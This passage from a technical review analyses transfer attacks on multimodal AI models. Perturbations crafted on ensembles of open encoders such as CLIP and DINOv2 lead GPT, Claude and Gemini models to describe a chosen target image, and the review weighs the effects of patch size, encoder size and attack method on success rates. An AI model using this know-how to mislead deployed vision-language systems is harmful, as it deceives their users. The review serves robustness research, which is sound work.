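| DINOv2 | S/14 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | B/14 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| | L/14 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
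| LAION-trained CLIP | B/32 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| | B/16 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | L/14 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The decline in the first two families remains after the correction, but most of it occurs at the last step. DINOv2 L scores below DINOv2 B on all seven shared columns, as does OpenAI's L/14 relative to B/16. DINOv2 S scores above DINOv2 B on five columns and below it on two.

Within the DINOv2 family, perturbations from smaller encoders also transfer better. DINOv2 S is about a quarter the size of B and L is about four times its size, but on B the perturbations from S reach 0.45 and those from L only 0.32. On S, perturbations from L reach just 0.12, less than those from five of the six CLIP encoders, even though CLIP is trained differently from DINOv2.

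The LAION-trained encoders do not follow this pattern. Their published averages have no clear order, and on shared columns the largest encoder is slightly ahead, but the label of that encoder's row is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues list LAION-trained encoders of the H and G classes among their models but no LAION-trained L/14. They also say they kept encoders that did well in the matrix, yet their final ensemble contains a G/14 that has no row of its own.

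The row may therefore be a mislabelled larger encoder, and its scores make this more plausible. It averages 0.33 on the four columns outside both CLIP families (the three DINOv2 encoders and BLIP-2), while OpenAI's L/14 averages 0.21. On the same columns, the gap between LAION and OpenAI training is much smaller for B/32 (0.27 against 0.22) and B/16 (0.28 against 0.26). If the row belongs to an encoder with one or two billion parameters, a very large surrogate in the matrix transfers better than its smaller relatives. If the label is right, the encoder has the same architecture as OpenAI's L/14, and the gap comes from training.

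A larger surrogate may also be more useful against a larger victim. When the victim changes from the small DINOv2 encoder to the large one, the score of OpenAI's B/32 falls from 0.21 to 0.09, while that of OpenAI's L/14 hardly changes (0.10 and 0.12). The score of BLIP-2, whose image encoder has about a billion parameters, rises from 0.15 to 0.26. Commercial models probably use large encoders, so an average over mostly small victims could understate the value of large surrogates.

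The BLIP-2 column gives little support to this idea, though. OpenAI's L/14 reaches 0.48 there, between B/32 (0.46) and B/16 (0.51), and DINOv2 S, with a fourteenth of the parameters of DINOv2 L, does better than it. A surrogate can be much smaller than the encoder it is used against.

### Transfer within and across patch sizes

The DINOv2 and BLIP-2 encoders all have 14-pixel patches, so including them in a comparison of patch sizes would confuse the effect of patch size with that of training. The table below averages the scores of the six CLIP encoders only, with the disputed label taken as correct. Each cell is the average of only two or four scores.

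| Perturbation made on | Scored on 14-pixel patches | Scored on 16-pixel patches | Scored on 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-pixel patches | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 16-pixel patches | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 32-pixel patches | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

A shared patch size helps only when the patches are 32 pixels wide. On OpenAI's B/32, perturbations made on the LAION-trained B/32 reach 0.58, while those from the other eight encoders reach between 0.30 and 0.39. On the LAION-trained B/32, perturbations from OpenAI's B/32 reach 0.49, and those from the other encoders reach at most 0.34. Each comparison uses a single target encoder, so differences in baseline similarity cannot explain these gaps.

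Encoders with 16-pixel patches don't follow this pattern. On the LAION-trained B/16, the best surrogate is the LAION-trained B/32 at 0.61, ahead of OpenAI's B/16 at 0.53. Transfer from B/32 to B/16 reaches 0.55 for OpenAI's pair and 0.61 for the LAION-trained pair, but only 0.37 and 0.34 in the opposite direction. Encoder size, resolution and training data are nearly the same within each pair, but some of the difference may come from the baselines, since these figures are in different columns.

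Among the CLIP encoders only, those with patch size 32 are the hardest to attack with perturbations made outside that group. Perturbations made on CLIP encoders of any patch size score even lower on DINOv2 (0.09 to 0.27). Perturbations made on DINOv2 also score slightly higher on OpenAI's B/32 (0.30 to 0.32) than on OpenAI's L/14 (0.25 to 0.29), although DINOv2 and L/14 have the same patch size. Differences in training can evidently matter more than matching patch sizes.

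A different kind of attack produced the same ranking of OpenAI's three encoders. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) perturbed pictures so that CLIP predicted the same label but the heat map of relevant patches moved. They measured the overlap between the most relevant patches before and after the attack, so a lower overlap means a stronger effect.

| Made on | Overlap on B/32 | Overlap on B/16 | Overlap on L/14 |
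|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| B/16 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| L/14 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Perturbations from B/32 transferred best to both other encoders, and those from L/14 transferred worst. Perturbations from the other encoders also affected B/32 least, but this comparison is less reliable because the overlap may depend on the number of patches. This attack changes the representations of individual patches rather than the embedding of the whole image, so its agreement with the matrix is some additional evidence. The results do not show whether L/14 transfers poorly because of its size or its patch size.

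### The patch grid as an explanation

Zhao and colleagues attribute poor transfer partly to the patch grid. The first layer of a vision transformer turns the pixel values $p_i$ of patch $i$ into a token $z_i$:

$$z_i=Wp_i+e_i$$

Here $W$ holds the learned weights, which are the same for every patch, and $e_i$ marks the patch's position. The gradient that guides the attack passes back through the same weights. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the attack's objective,

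$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i}=W^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

These equations show why M-Attack's gradients change so much when the crop moves slightly. After a shift of one pixel, every pixel is multiplied by a different part of $W$, and attention then mixes the resulting changes across all the tokens. The gradients are also mostly concentrated in a few narrow spikes, so a shift of a few pixels can misalign them. Averaging over crops in M-Attack-V2 raised the similarity between successive gradients to only about 0.2.

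ResNet-50's gradients are more stable because it slides small, overlapping filters across the picture, so a small shift mostly moves the gradient along with the content. The evidence for this contrast is example gradient maps, but other research supports the general point. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) notes that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, which are not perfectly stable either, because they shrink the picture between layers. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a source of instability separate from that shrinking.

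Besides the grid, the possible causes given in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, 2023) are position embeddings and, in some designs, attention that uses only a sample of the tokens. The accuracy of Twins, one such design, fell from 80.57% to 62.40% when the pictures shifted by a few pixels.

Grid sensitivity makes the attack noisy on any vision transformer, including one with the same patch size as the victim, so it does not by itself explain why attacks transfer well from B/32 to B/16 but poorly from B/16 to B/32. The matrix cannot be used to test the contrast with ResNet-50, because all ten encoders are vision transformers.

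The lopsided transfer may come from the dimensions of the first layer, though these experiments did not test this. A 32-pixel patch has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which B/32 compresses into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of change within each patch have no effect on B/32. A 16-pixel patch has exactly 768 colour values, so any change can in principle affect B/16. Much of a perturbation made on B/16 could therefore be lost on B/32, while one made on B/32 would lose little on B/16.

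Zhao and colleagues also point to attention maps, in which the encoders they selected concentrate on the main object, while those they discarded spread their attention over the background. Perturbations to the main object may transfer better because any encoder has to represent it. This explanation doesn't depend on patch size or encoder size, but the evidence for it is example images.

### From embedding similarity to a victim's answer

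Higher similarity to the target image does not ensure that a victim will describe that image. If a picture of a dog is altered until its similarity to a plate of food reaches 0.4, its embedding may still be closer to that of the original picture. The matrix includes only similarity to the target, so it does not show which content would dominate. Scores of 0.5 or 0.6 between open encoders are therefore consistent with single encoders succeeding at most 5% of the time on current commercial models, although those tests used the older AttackVLM.

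*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) applies a stricter test, in which only the top match counts, to a different kind of image, which looks almost empty but has the embedding of a chosen picture. Images made on CLIP B/16 succeeded 93.9% of the time on B/16 itself, 1.1% on B/32 and 0.6% on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Transfer from B/32 to B/16 was 0.4%, so the large advantage of that direction in the matrix does not appear here. These images have no ordinary content and may depend more on the peculiarities of one encoder.

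The matrix also includes few of the large encoders needed to judge the effect of size. No row is labelled as an H, g or bigG encoder, and BLIP-2 is the only surrogate that certainly has more than 304 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues used the scores only to narrow the choice of encoders. They dropped DINOv2 L and BLIP-2 for poor transfer, but kept considering OpenAI's L/14 even though its average was lower than BLIP-2's. They chose their final ensemble by testing sets of encoders on commercial models.

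## One patch size against mixed patch sizes on commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tested ten sets of encoders on commercial models. Four were pairs with a single patch size, and six were mixtures of four encoders. They could not test every set of four, because their dozen or so candidates allow several hundred.

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons before answering) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models, and results can be very different on newer ones. The final ensemble's success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but fell from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra. The older results are still useful because one team kept the attack method fixed and changed only the encoders. All the rates come from 100 image pairs, with an ASR threshold of 0.3.

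### What M-Attack-V2 changes

M-Attack-V2 keeps M-Attack's random crops but averages the gradients of several crops at each step. It also matches each crop to a few auxiliary pictures that resemble the target image. If the target shows a plate of pasta, the auxiliary pictures might show other plates of food. With $T_1,\dots,T_K$ for the crops, $a_1,\dots,a_P$ for the auxiliary pictures and $\lambda$ for their weight, the objective is roughly

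$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{Km}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\cos\big(f_j(T_k(x+\delta)),f_j(t)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\cos\big(f_j(T_k(x+\delta)),f_j(a_p)\big)\Big]$$

The attack also carries part of each gradient over to later steps (momentum), so that corners and other areas that few crops include still receive changes. Finally, it uses four encoders instead of three: OpenAI's B/16 and B/32, the LAION-trained B/32, and a LAION-trained encoder labelled G/14. G/14 is most likely the g/14 that M-Attack already used, because the paper's table of identifiers labels bigG as BG/14, and its list of candidates names G/14 and BG/14 separately. However, the table has no entry for g/14, so G/14 could still be bigG. The names and parameter counts below assume that G/14 is g/14, in which case the only new encoder is the LAION-trained B/32.

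This second B/32 probably accounts for most of the improvement on Claude 3.7, where M-Attack succeeded on 37% of pairs and M-Attack-V2 on 67%. When Zhao and colleagues switched off both the crop averaging and the auxiliary pictures, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 62%. Switching off only the momentum lowered success by 1 point. Most of the remaining 25-point gain must therefore come from the second B/32 or from a change of optimiser.

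The result for a faster version that averages only two crops does not fit this account. It beat M-Attack on Claude 3.7 by only 13 points, although it should do at least as well as a version with no averaging. The faster version may have used different encoders.

### Pairs with one patch size

In these experiments, "L32" and "L16" mean the LAION-trained B/32 and B/16, which are Base encoders, not Large ones. However, "L14" in the patch-14 pair appears to be OpenAI's L/14, which is Large. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

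| Pair | Patch size | Combined parameters | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 from OpenAI and LAION | 32 | 176 million | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| B/16 from OpenAI and LAION | 16 | 172 million | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| OpenAI L/14 and LAION g/14 | 14 | 1.3 billion | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| DINOv2 S/14 and B/14 | 14 | 108 million | 91 | 5 | 81 |

The DINOv2 pair is Small and Base in the results but Base and Large in the accompanying text. Small and Base is more likely, because Zhao and colleagues had already dropped the Large version for poor transfer.

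The patch-32 and patch-16 pairs give the cleanest test so far of patch size on commercial models. Each pair has one OpenAI and one LAION-trained Base encoder, so little besides patch size differs between them. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches raised success by 17 points on GPT-4o and 32 on Gemini, but lowered it by 54 on Claude. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% intervals on these differences are ±9 to 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The drop on Claude matches M-Attack's earlier finding that B/32 matters most on that model.

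Encoder size made much less difference. The patch-14 CLIP pair has almost eight times as many parameters as the patch-16 pair, but the two scored within 2 points on GPT-4o and Gemini. On Claude, the larger pair scored 6% and the smaller one 16%, a gap that is probably real but could be due to chance. On GPT-4o, both pairs are so close to 100% that a benefit from size would be hard to detect.

The DINOv2 pair helps separate the effect of patch size from the effects of other properties. It has about a twelfth of the parameters of the patch-14 CLIP pair and was trained without captions, yet the two pairs did equally badly on Claude. The main feature they share is the 14-pixel patch. On Gemini, the DINOv2 pair scored 11 points lower than the CLIP pair, which could be due to its training or its size.

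Keyword matching shows the same split. At the lowest level, the patch-32 pair reached 46% on Claude, against 16% for patch 16, 7% for the patch-14 CLIP pair and 9% for DINOv2. This 46% is well below the pair's ASR of 70%, while on GPT-4o and Gemini the two rates are within 3 points of each other. Claude's descriptions of these images apparently often matched the target's general theme without naming its subject.

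### Mixtures of four encoders

Zhao and colleagues made the mixtures by adding two encoders with smaller patches to the patch-32 pair. The table shows the ASR and the strictest keyword rate, which requires all keywords to match, both in per cent. "OA" and "LA" again stand for OpenAI and LAION training.

| Added to the two B/32 encoders | ASR: GPT-4o | ASR: Claude 3.7 | ASR: Gemini 2.5 Pro | All keywords: GPT-4o | All keywords: Claude 3.7 | All keywords: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
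|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 70 | 59 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| OA B/16, LA B/16 (all Base) | 99 | 68 | 90 | 26 | 7 | 16 |
| OA B/16, DINOv2 B | 98 | 63 | 96 | 19 | 7 | 23 |
| OA B/16, DINOv2 S | 97 | 59 | 90 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| LA B/16, g/14 | 99 | 73 | 93 | 23 | 9 | 19 |
| DINOv2 B, g/14 | 97 | 65 | 93 | 28 | 9 | 22 |
| OA B/16, g/14 (chosen) | 99 | 67 | 97 | 40 | 11 | 22 |

Every addition raised success to at least 97% on GPT-4o and at least 90% on Gemini. Success on Claude stayed between 59% and 73%, so the coarse encoders kept most of their effect even though they now made up only half of the average.

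The mixtures did not clearly beat the best pair on any single victim, though. The highest rates were 99% for a mixture and 96% for a pair on GPT-4o, 73% and 70% on Claude 3.7, and 97% and 92% on Gemini, and all three gaps could be due to chance. Mixing patch sizes helped mainly because the same perturbed image could mislead all three victims. For Claude 3.7 alone, two small encoders with coarse patches did about as well as any mixture.

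Mixing patch sizes may still make the victim's answer more specific. At the lowest keyword level on Claude, all six mixtures (48 to 57%) scored higher than the patch-32 pair (46%). None of these differences is convincing by itself, and the mixtures also have four encoders rather than two. Zhao and colleagues did not test four encoders of a single patch size, which would be a fairer comparison.

All six mixtures contain both B/32 encoders, so they also cannot show whether one would have been enough. M-Attack's three encoders include only one B/32 and reached 37% on Claude 3.7, but with a different attack method.

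### Replacing a small encoder with a much larger one

The chosen set differs from the all-Base set only in replacing the LAION-trained B/16 (86 million parameters) with g/14 (about 1 billion). This swap raises the total from about 350 million parameters to 1.3 billion and adds 14-pixel patches. ASR stayed at 99% on GPT-4o, fell from 68% to 67% on Claude, and rose from 90% to 97% on Gemini.

The next table gives the change in percentage points for each measure, with an approximate 95% interval. The intervals are probably slightly too wide because they treat the two runs as separate samples.

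| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0 ± 3 | −1 ± 13 | +7 ± 7 |
| At least a quarter of keywords | +4 ± 9 | +2 ± 14 | +7 ± 10 |
| At least half of keywords | +13 ± 12 | 0 ± 13 | +15 ± 13 |
| All keywords | +14 ± 13 | +4 ± 8 | +6 ± 11 |

At the strictest keyword level, the chosen set leads on all three victims, but only the 14-point lead on GPT-4o exceeds the sampling error, and barely. Three other differences are similarly borderline, namely ASR on Gemini and the middle keyword level on both GPT-4o and Gemini. If g/14 had no effect, four such results among twelve would be surprising, even allowing for the overlap between the measures. There is no sign of a benefit on Claude.

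Zhao and colleagues chose the set because it had the best overall scores of the six, coming first or joint first on seven of the twelve measures. This weakens the evidence, because the winner's lead in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck and tends to shrink in a new test.

The 40% on GPT-4o looks particularly lucky. The other two mixtures with g/14 reached only 23% and 28%, and those without it reached 19% to 26%. Replacing OpenAI's B/16 in the chosen set with the same-sized LAION-trained B/16 lowered the rate from 40% to 23%, a larger change than adding g/14 made.

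Later tests of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-4o also gave lower rates. With the same target images but different source images, the strictest keyword rate was 24% for aerial pictures and 27% for chest X-rays. After JPEG compression of the original perturbed images, it was 20%, although the ASR was still 97%. The changes to the images may explain part of the drop, but none of these tests reproduced the 40% rate.

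On Gemini, replacing g/14 with the much smaller DINOv2 B only changed the ASR from 97% to 96% and the share of images that matched all keywords from 22% to 23%. DINOv2 B has about as many parameters as the B/16 that g/14 replaced, so the improvement over the all-Base set could come entirely from 14-pixel patches or greater variety rather than size.

Averaging the three mixtures with g/14 and the three without it reduces the influence of any one run. The average ASR with g/14 is 98% on GPT-4o, the same as without it, compared with 68% against 63% on Claude and 94% against 92% on Gemini. At the strictest keyword level, the averages with and without g/14 are 30% and 23% on GPT-4o, 10% and 7% on Claude, and 21% and 19% on Gemini. A benefit of a few points from g/14 is plausible, but 100 image pairs are too few to establish it.

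DINOv2 allows one comparison in which only encoder size changes. Replacing DINOv2 S with DINOv2 B, which has about four times as many parameters, raised the ASR by 1 point on GPT-4o, 4 on Claude and 6 on Gemini. At the strictest keyword level, the changes were −6, −1 and +6 points. All of these differences are within sampling error. With 1,000 pairs, the interval for a difference such as 90% against 97% on Gemini would extend only about 2 points either way.

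### Does Claude's own encoder have coarse patches?

Claude 3.7's image encoder may have coarse patches, which could explain the results on that model if perturbations transfer best between encoders that divide a picture in similar ways. Claude 3.7 responded somewhat like a B/32 encoder. In the earlier tests among open encoders, perturbations transferred to OpenAI's B/32 best from the other B/32, followed by encoders with 16-pixel patches, CLIP encoders with 14-pixel patches and DINOv2. The four pairs rank in the same order on Claude, although the last two are practically tied.

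This explanation is untested because the encoder's architecture is undisclosed, but Anthropic's *Vision* guide offers a partial clue. According to the guide, Claude processes images in blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, each counted as one visual token. Li and colleagues resized their images to 224 × 224 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues followed their protocol. An image of that size gives 8 × 8 = 64 tokens, which is much closer to the 49 of B/32 than to the 196 of B/16 or the 256 of a patch-14 encoder.

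The guide covers models newer than Claude 3.7, but the older ones may have used the same grid. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude scaled down images with a side longer than 1,568 pixels, and 1,568 is exactly 56 × 28.

Even so, a visual token may cover more than one encoder patch. The open model Qwen2.5-VL encodes 14-pixel patches and then merges each group of four into one token, so its tokens also cover 28 × 28 pixels. Claude might also merge patches. Merging could favour coarse perturbations, and in Jia and colleagues' tests B/32 alone beat B/16 alone on Qwen2.5-VL. But g/14 did best of all on Qwen2.5-VL and had almost no effect on Claude, so merging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

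Token counts for GPT models are another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a 1,024-pixel square image into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, so each patch is 32 pixels wide. If these counts revealed the encoder's patch size and a matching patch size were enough for good transfer, the patch-32 pair should do especially well on GPT models, but it was the weakest of the four on GPT-4o. This result does not directly refute those assumptions, because OpenAI may have processed images differently for GPT-4o than for the models in the calculator.

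Another possible explanation is that Claude shrank the images before encoding them, which would blur fine patterns but preserve coarse ones. The documentation makes this unlikely for 224-pixel images, which are far below the 2025 size limit. The current guide also lists a 200-pixel square image as "not resized". Undocumented resizing inside the encoder remains possible.

Claude's image processing might also smooth or compress pictures without changing their size. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, barely changed M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude 3.7 (67% before and 68% after) but reduced it from 97% to 82% on Gemini. This fits the idea that attacks on Claude succeed mainly through coarse patterns.

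The result was different with DiffPure, a stronger treatment that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. At its milder setting, DiffPure cut the attack success rate from 67% to 20% on Claude, from 97% to 56% on Gemini and from 99% to 72% on GPT-4o. The perturbations that work on Claude are therefore not more robust in general.

Researchers could test whether smoothing is enough to explain Claude's pattern by blurring the images made with the patch-16 and patch-32 pairs before submitting them to GPT-4o. If mild blurring made the patch-16 images fail while the patch-32 images still worked, smoothing alone could produce the pattern. If both kinds still worked, mild smoothing would be an unlikely cause.

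Testing the effect of the victim's patch size requires open models. Researchers could train several versions of one multimodal model that differ only in patch size, or in whether they merge tokens after encoding, and run the same four pairs on each. If the patch-32 pair did best only on versions with coarse patches, that would support the resemblance explanation. If it also did best on versions that merge fine patches, Claude's results would be weak evidence of its encoder's patch size. Anthropic could test its own encoder more directly by measuring how far each pair's perturbations move an image's embedding towards that of the target image.

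An explanation that holds for Claude 3.7 may not hold for later Claude models. On Claude 4.0, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on only 30% of pairs, far below its rates on Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Changes in the encoder, the image processing or the training could have caused these differences.

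## Ensembles made only of large encoders

Most of the ensembles tested so far contain Base encoders. The one CLIP pair without any, OpenAI's L/14 with g/14, did well on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but almost always failed on Claude 3.7. *VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026) uses eight large encoders, the smallest of which has almost five times as many parameters as B/32. This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who developed M-Attack-V2.

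| Encoder | Parameters (image encoder only) | Input resolution | Tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP H/14 | 632 million | 224 | 256 | 2.5 billion captioned web images |
| CLIP H/14 | 632 million | 224 | 256 | DFN-5B |
| CLIP H/14 at 378 | 633 million | 378 | 729 | DFN-5B |
| CLIPA H/14 | 632 million | 336 | 576 | DataComp-1B |
| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 428 million | 224 | 256 | WebLI |
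| SigLIP SO400M/14 at 384 | 428 million | 384 | 729 | WebLI |
| CLIP bigG/14 | 1.84 billion | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B |
| CLIP ConvNeXt XXL | about 850 million | 256 | 64 grid cells | LAION-2B |

MetaCLIP and CLIPA are versions of CLIP that other groups trained on different data. Together the eight encoders have about 6.1 billion parameters, five times as many as M-Attack's three. Seven are vision transformers with 14-pixel patches, and the eighth is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that reduces the picture to an 8 × 8 grid.

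### How VCP-Attack uses reference pictures

M-Attack moves the perturbed picture towards a single target image. VCP-Attack uses up to 50 reference pictures that share the target's content and up to 50 that share the source's, and moves the perturbed picture's embedding towards the first group and away from the second. If the source shows a dog and the target shows a plate of food, the perturbed picture must become more like pictures of food and less like pictures of dogs.

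The attack also ignores most of each embedding. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most, and VCP-Attack applies it to the perturbed picture and its references. With the leading directions as the columns of $U_j$, the attack replaces the embedding $z_j$ from encoder $j$ with the much shorter

$$\tilde z_j=U_j^{\top}z_j$$

and compares pictures using only these ten numbers. Among pictures of dogs and food, the first direction will probably separate the two subjects, while the weaker ones may reflect lighting or peculiarities of the encoder.

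### From eight encoders to four

Zhao, Du and colleagues repeated the attack on seven open victim models, using either six or four of the encoders. The table shows the ASR in per cent.

| Victim | Four encoders | Six encoders | Eight encoders | Loss from eight to four (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 93.2 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 83.2 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 9.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 85.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 8.8 |
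| Ovis-16B | 93.3 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.0 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.3 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 5.7 |
| Average | 87.6 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 6.6 |

The paper gives the six-encoder average as 92.9% in one place and 93.1% in another. The seven rates average 93.1%.

The figures do not support the claim by Zhao, Du and colleagues that using fewer encoders weakens the attack most on large victims, such as InternVL3-38B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Among the Qwen models, the attack weakened most on the smallest and least on the largest. It did weaken less on InternVL3-14B than on the two larger InternVL3 models, but those two also have a different image encoder, with about 6 billion parameters instead of 300 million.

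Even that difference mostly disappears when measured by failure rate instead of success rate. Going from eight encoders to four roughly doubled the failure rate on both InternVL3-14B (from 3.3% to 6.8%) and InternVL3-38B (from 7.6% to 16.8%). Across all seven victims, it rose by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.6. When the failure rate roughly doubles, the success rate falls by more percentage points on a victim where the attack already failed more often.

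The two steps improved the attack on different victims. Going from four encoders to six added about 9 points on InternVL3-38B and 78B. Going from six to eight changed nothing on the InternVL3 models but added 1.6 to 3.4 points on the Qwen models. The gain from an additional encoder therefore depends on the victim and probably on which encoder is added, but the ablation table gives the number of encoders without naming them.

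### Memory and running time

The computation in one pass through a vision transformer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, bigG takes about 110 times as much computation as B/32, and H/14 takes almost three times as much at 378 pixels as at 224. The g/14 in M-Attack's ensemble accounts for more than 90% of the ensemble's computation.

The next table shows the time needed for 1,000 images on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) and the average ASR on the seven open victims.

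| Attack | Encoders | Hours | GPU memory | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | B/16, B/32, g/14 | 31.8 | not given | 71.9 |
| FOA-Attack | B/16, B/32, g/14 | 40.2 | not given | 70.9 |
| VCP-Attack | Four large | 20.3 | 28 GB | 87.6 |
| VCP-Attack | Six large | 30.7 | 45 GB | 93.1 |
| VCP-Attack | Eight large | 57.2 | 49 GB | 94.2 |

Adding the last two encoders nearly doubled the running time and improved the result by 1.1 points. They needed little additional memory, so they may have a moderate number of parameters and a high input resolution, but this is a guess.

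The times are a poor basis for comparing how long large and small encoders take. Any four of the eight encoders together have at least 2.1 billion parameters, against 1.2 billion for M-Attack's three, but the four-encoder attack finished in about two thirds of the time. The attacks must therefore differ in their number of steps or the efficiency of their code. Repeated principal component analysis also accounts for 29% of VCP-Attack's time. Without it, the eight encoders would need about 40 hours, the same as FOA-Attack.

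### Results on commercial models

VCP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time on average against GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 55.8% for M-Attack and 53.5% for FOA-Attack. Against an older trio of GPT, Claude and Gemini models, it averaged 83.1%, 16.8 points ahead of the best baseline, and reached 95.6% on GPT-4o.

The scoring differs from that of the other papers. The judge receives the victim's description and two short phrases, one for the source and one for the target, and picks the phrase that fits better. An attack succeeds if the judge picks the target in both possible orders. A vague or mixed description can pass this test if it fits the target phrase better, whereas *Omni-Attack* (2026), which uses several of the same encoders, counts a description containing both subjects as a failure. The absolute rates therefore can't be compared with rates at a threshold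 of 0.3 or 0.5.

The scoring may also affect the ranking of attacks. FOA-Attack did slightly worse than M-Attack here on both the open and the commercial victims, although it beat M-Attack on both Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models that Jia and colleagues tested.

The averages give lower bounds on the attack's success rate against Claude. If the three victims average 83.1% and the rate on GPT-4o is 95.6%, the rate on the older Claude model must be at least 54%, even if the attack never failed on Gemini. The same arithmetic gives at least 26% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair of L/14 and g/14 had reached only 6% on Claude 3.7. B/32 seemed to be essential for that model, but coarse patches are evidently not essential for every Claude model.

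The change could be due to the more lenient judge or the different method. ConvNeXt might also stand in for B/32, since each cell of its final grid corresponds to a 32-pixel square of its input, although each cell also takes in much of the surrounding picture. Nobody has tested the set on Claude without ConvNeXt.

### Whether encoder size explains the lead

Zhao, Du and colleagues ran each baseline from its official code with the recommended settings, which use the encoders B/16, B/32 and g/14. Their comparison therefore changes both the method and the encoders. The encoders also differ in more than size. The new attack uses eight instead of three, from five training sets instead of two, and three of the eight have input resolutions well above 224. Success tends to grow with the logarithm of the number of encoders, so the count alone could account for part of the lead.

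Running VCP-Attack on M-Attack's three encoders, and M-Attack on VCP-Attack's eight, would separate the causes, but neither experiment seems to have been published. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites VCP-Attack but does not include it among the six attacks tested against its own. Four of those six use B/16, B/32 and g/14, and two of those four add other encoders. Wang and colleagues give the same g/14 as the large encoder in M-Attack-V2, which makes it more likely that the "G/14" in that attack's ensemble is g/14 and not bigG.

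Nie and colleagues more than doubled M-Attack's average ASR on commercial models without changing its three encoders. Their attack, O-Attack, matches embeddings from several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last, adds captions of the source and target, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders as it runs. On ten commercial models, with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, the average ASR was 36.2% for M-Attack, 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 77.1% for O-Attack. O-Attack's 41-point gain over M-Attack is about twice VCP-Attack's lead on commercial models.

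M-Attack appears in both papers, so it can serve as a rough common baseline. The table compares each attack's failures with M-Attack's in the same test, averaged over three victim models. These are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for VCP-Attack, and GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 for the other two attacks.

| Attack | Encoders | ASR (%) | M-Attack's ASR in the same test (%) | Failures as a share of M-Attack's |
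|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCP-Attack | Eight large | 75.3 | 55.8 | 56% |
| M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack's three and a second B/32 | 63.2 | 36.7 | 58% |
| O-Attack | M-Attack's three | 79.9 | 36.7 | 32% |

VCP-Attack removed about the same share of M-Attack's failures as M-Attack-V2, whose only additional encoder has 88 million parameters. O-Attack removed considerably more. The comparison is crude because the judges and victims differ, but a lead over M-Attack as large as VCP-Attack's clearly does not require an ensemble made only of large encoders. These results don't show that small encoders alone would be enough, because M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack both include the large encoder g/14.

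The attack method also matters with other sets of encoders. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran their M-Attack-V2 on the five encoders used by a rival attack, MPCAttack, and beat that attack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. On the other three victims (Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5), both attacks succeeded on at least 98% of pairs, so there was little room for a difference.

VCP-Attack's own ablations are consistent with this. When Zhao, Du and colleagues kept all eight encoders but removed the reference pictures of the source's content, the average on the open victims fell from 94.2% to 86.2%, a slightly larger decrease than from removing four large encoders. Reducing the reference pictures from 50 of each kind to 5 lowered the average to 89.4%.

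The reduced version without source references still beat M-Attack by 14 points. Some of that gap may well come from the encoders, but this version also keeps two features that M-Attack lacks, multiple target references and the restriction to leading directions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of encoder size.

A cleaner test of encoder size would keep the method and the number of encoders fixed and replace each large encoder with a Base one trained in a similar way. MetaCLIP, SigLIP and LAION-trained CLIP, for instance, all come in B/16 versions. This swap would preserve much of the variety in training data and change the patch size only from 14 to 16 pixels.

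### Overlap of the leading directions

Large encoders trained on captioned pictures may be partly redundant. Zhao, Du and colleagues measured this by passing the same 1,000 pictures through all eight and comparing the ten directions in which each encoder's embeddings vary most:

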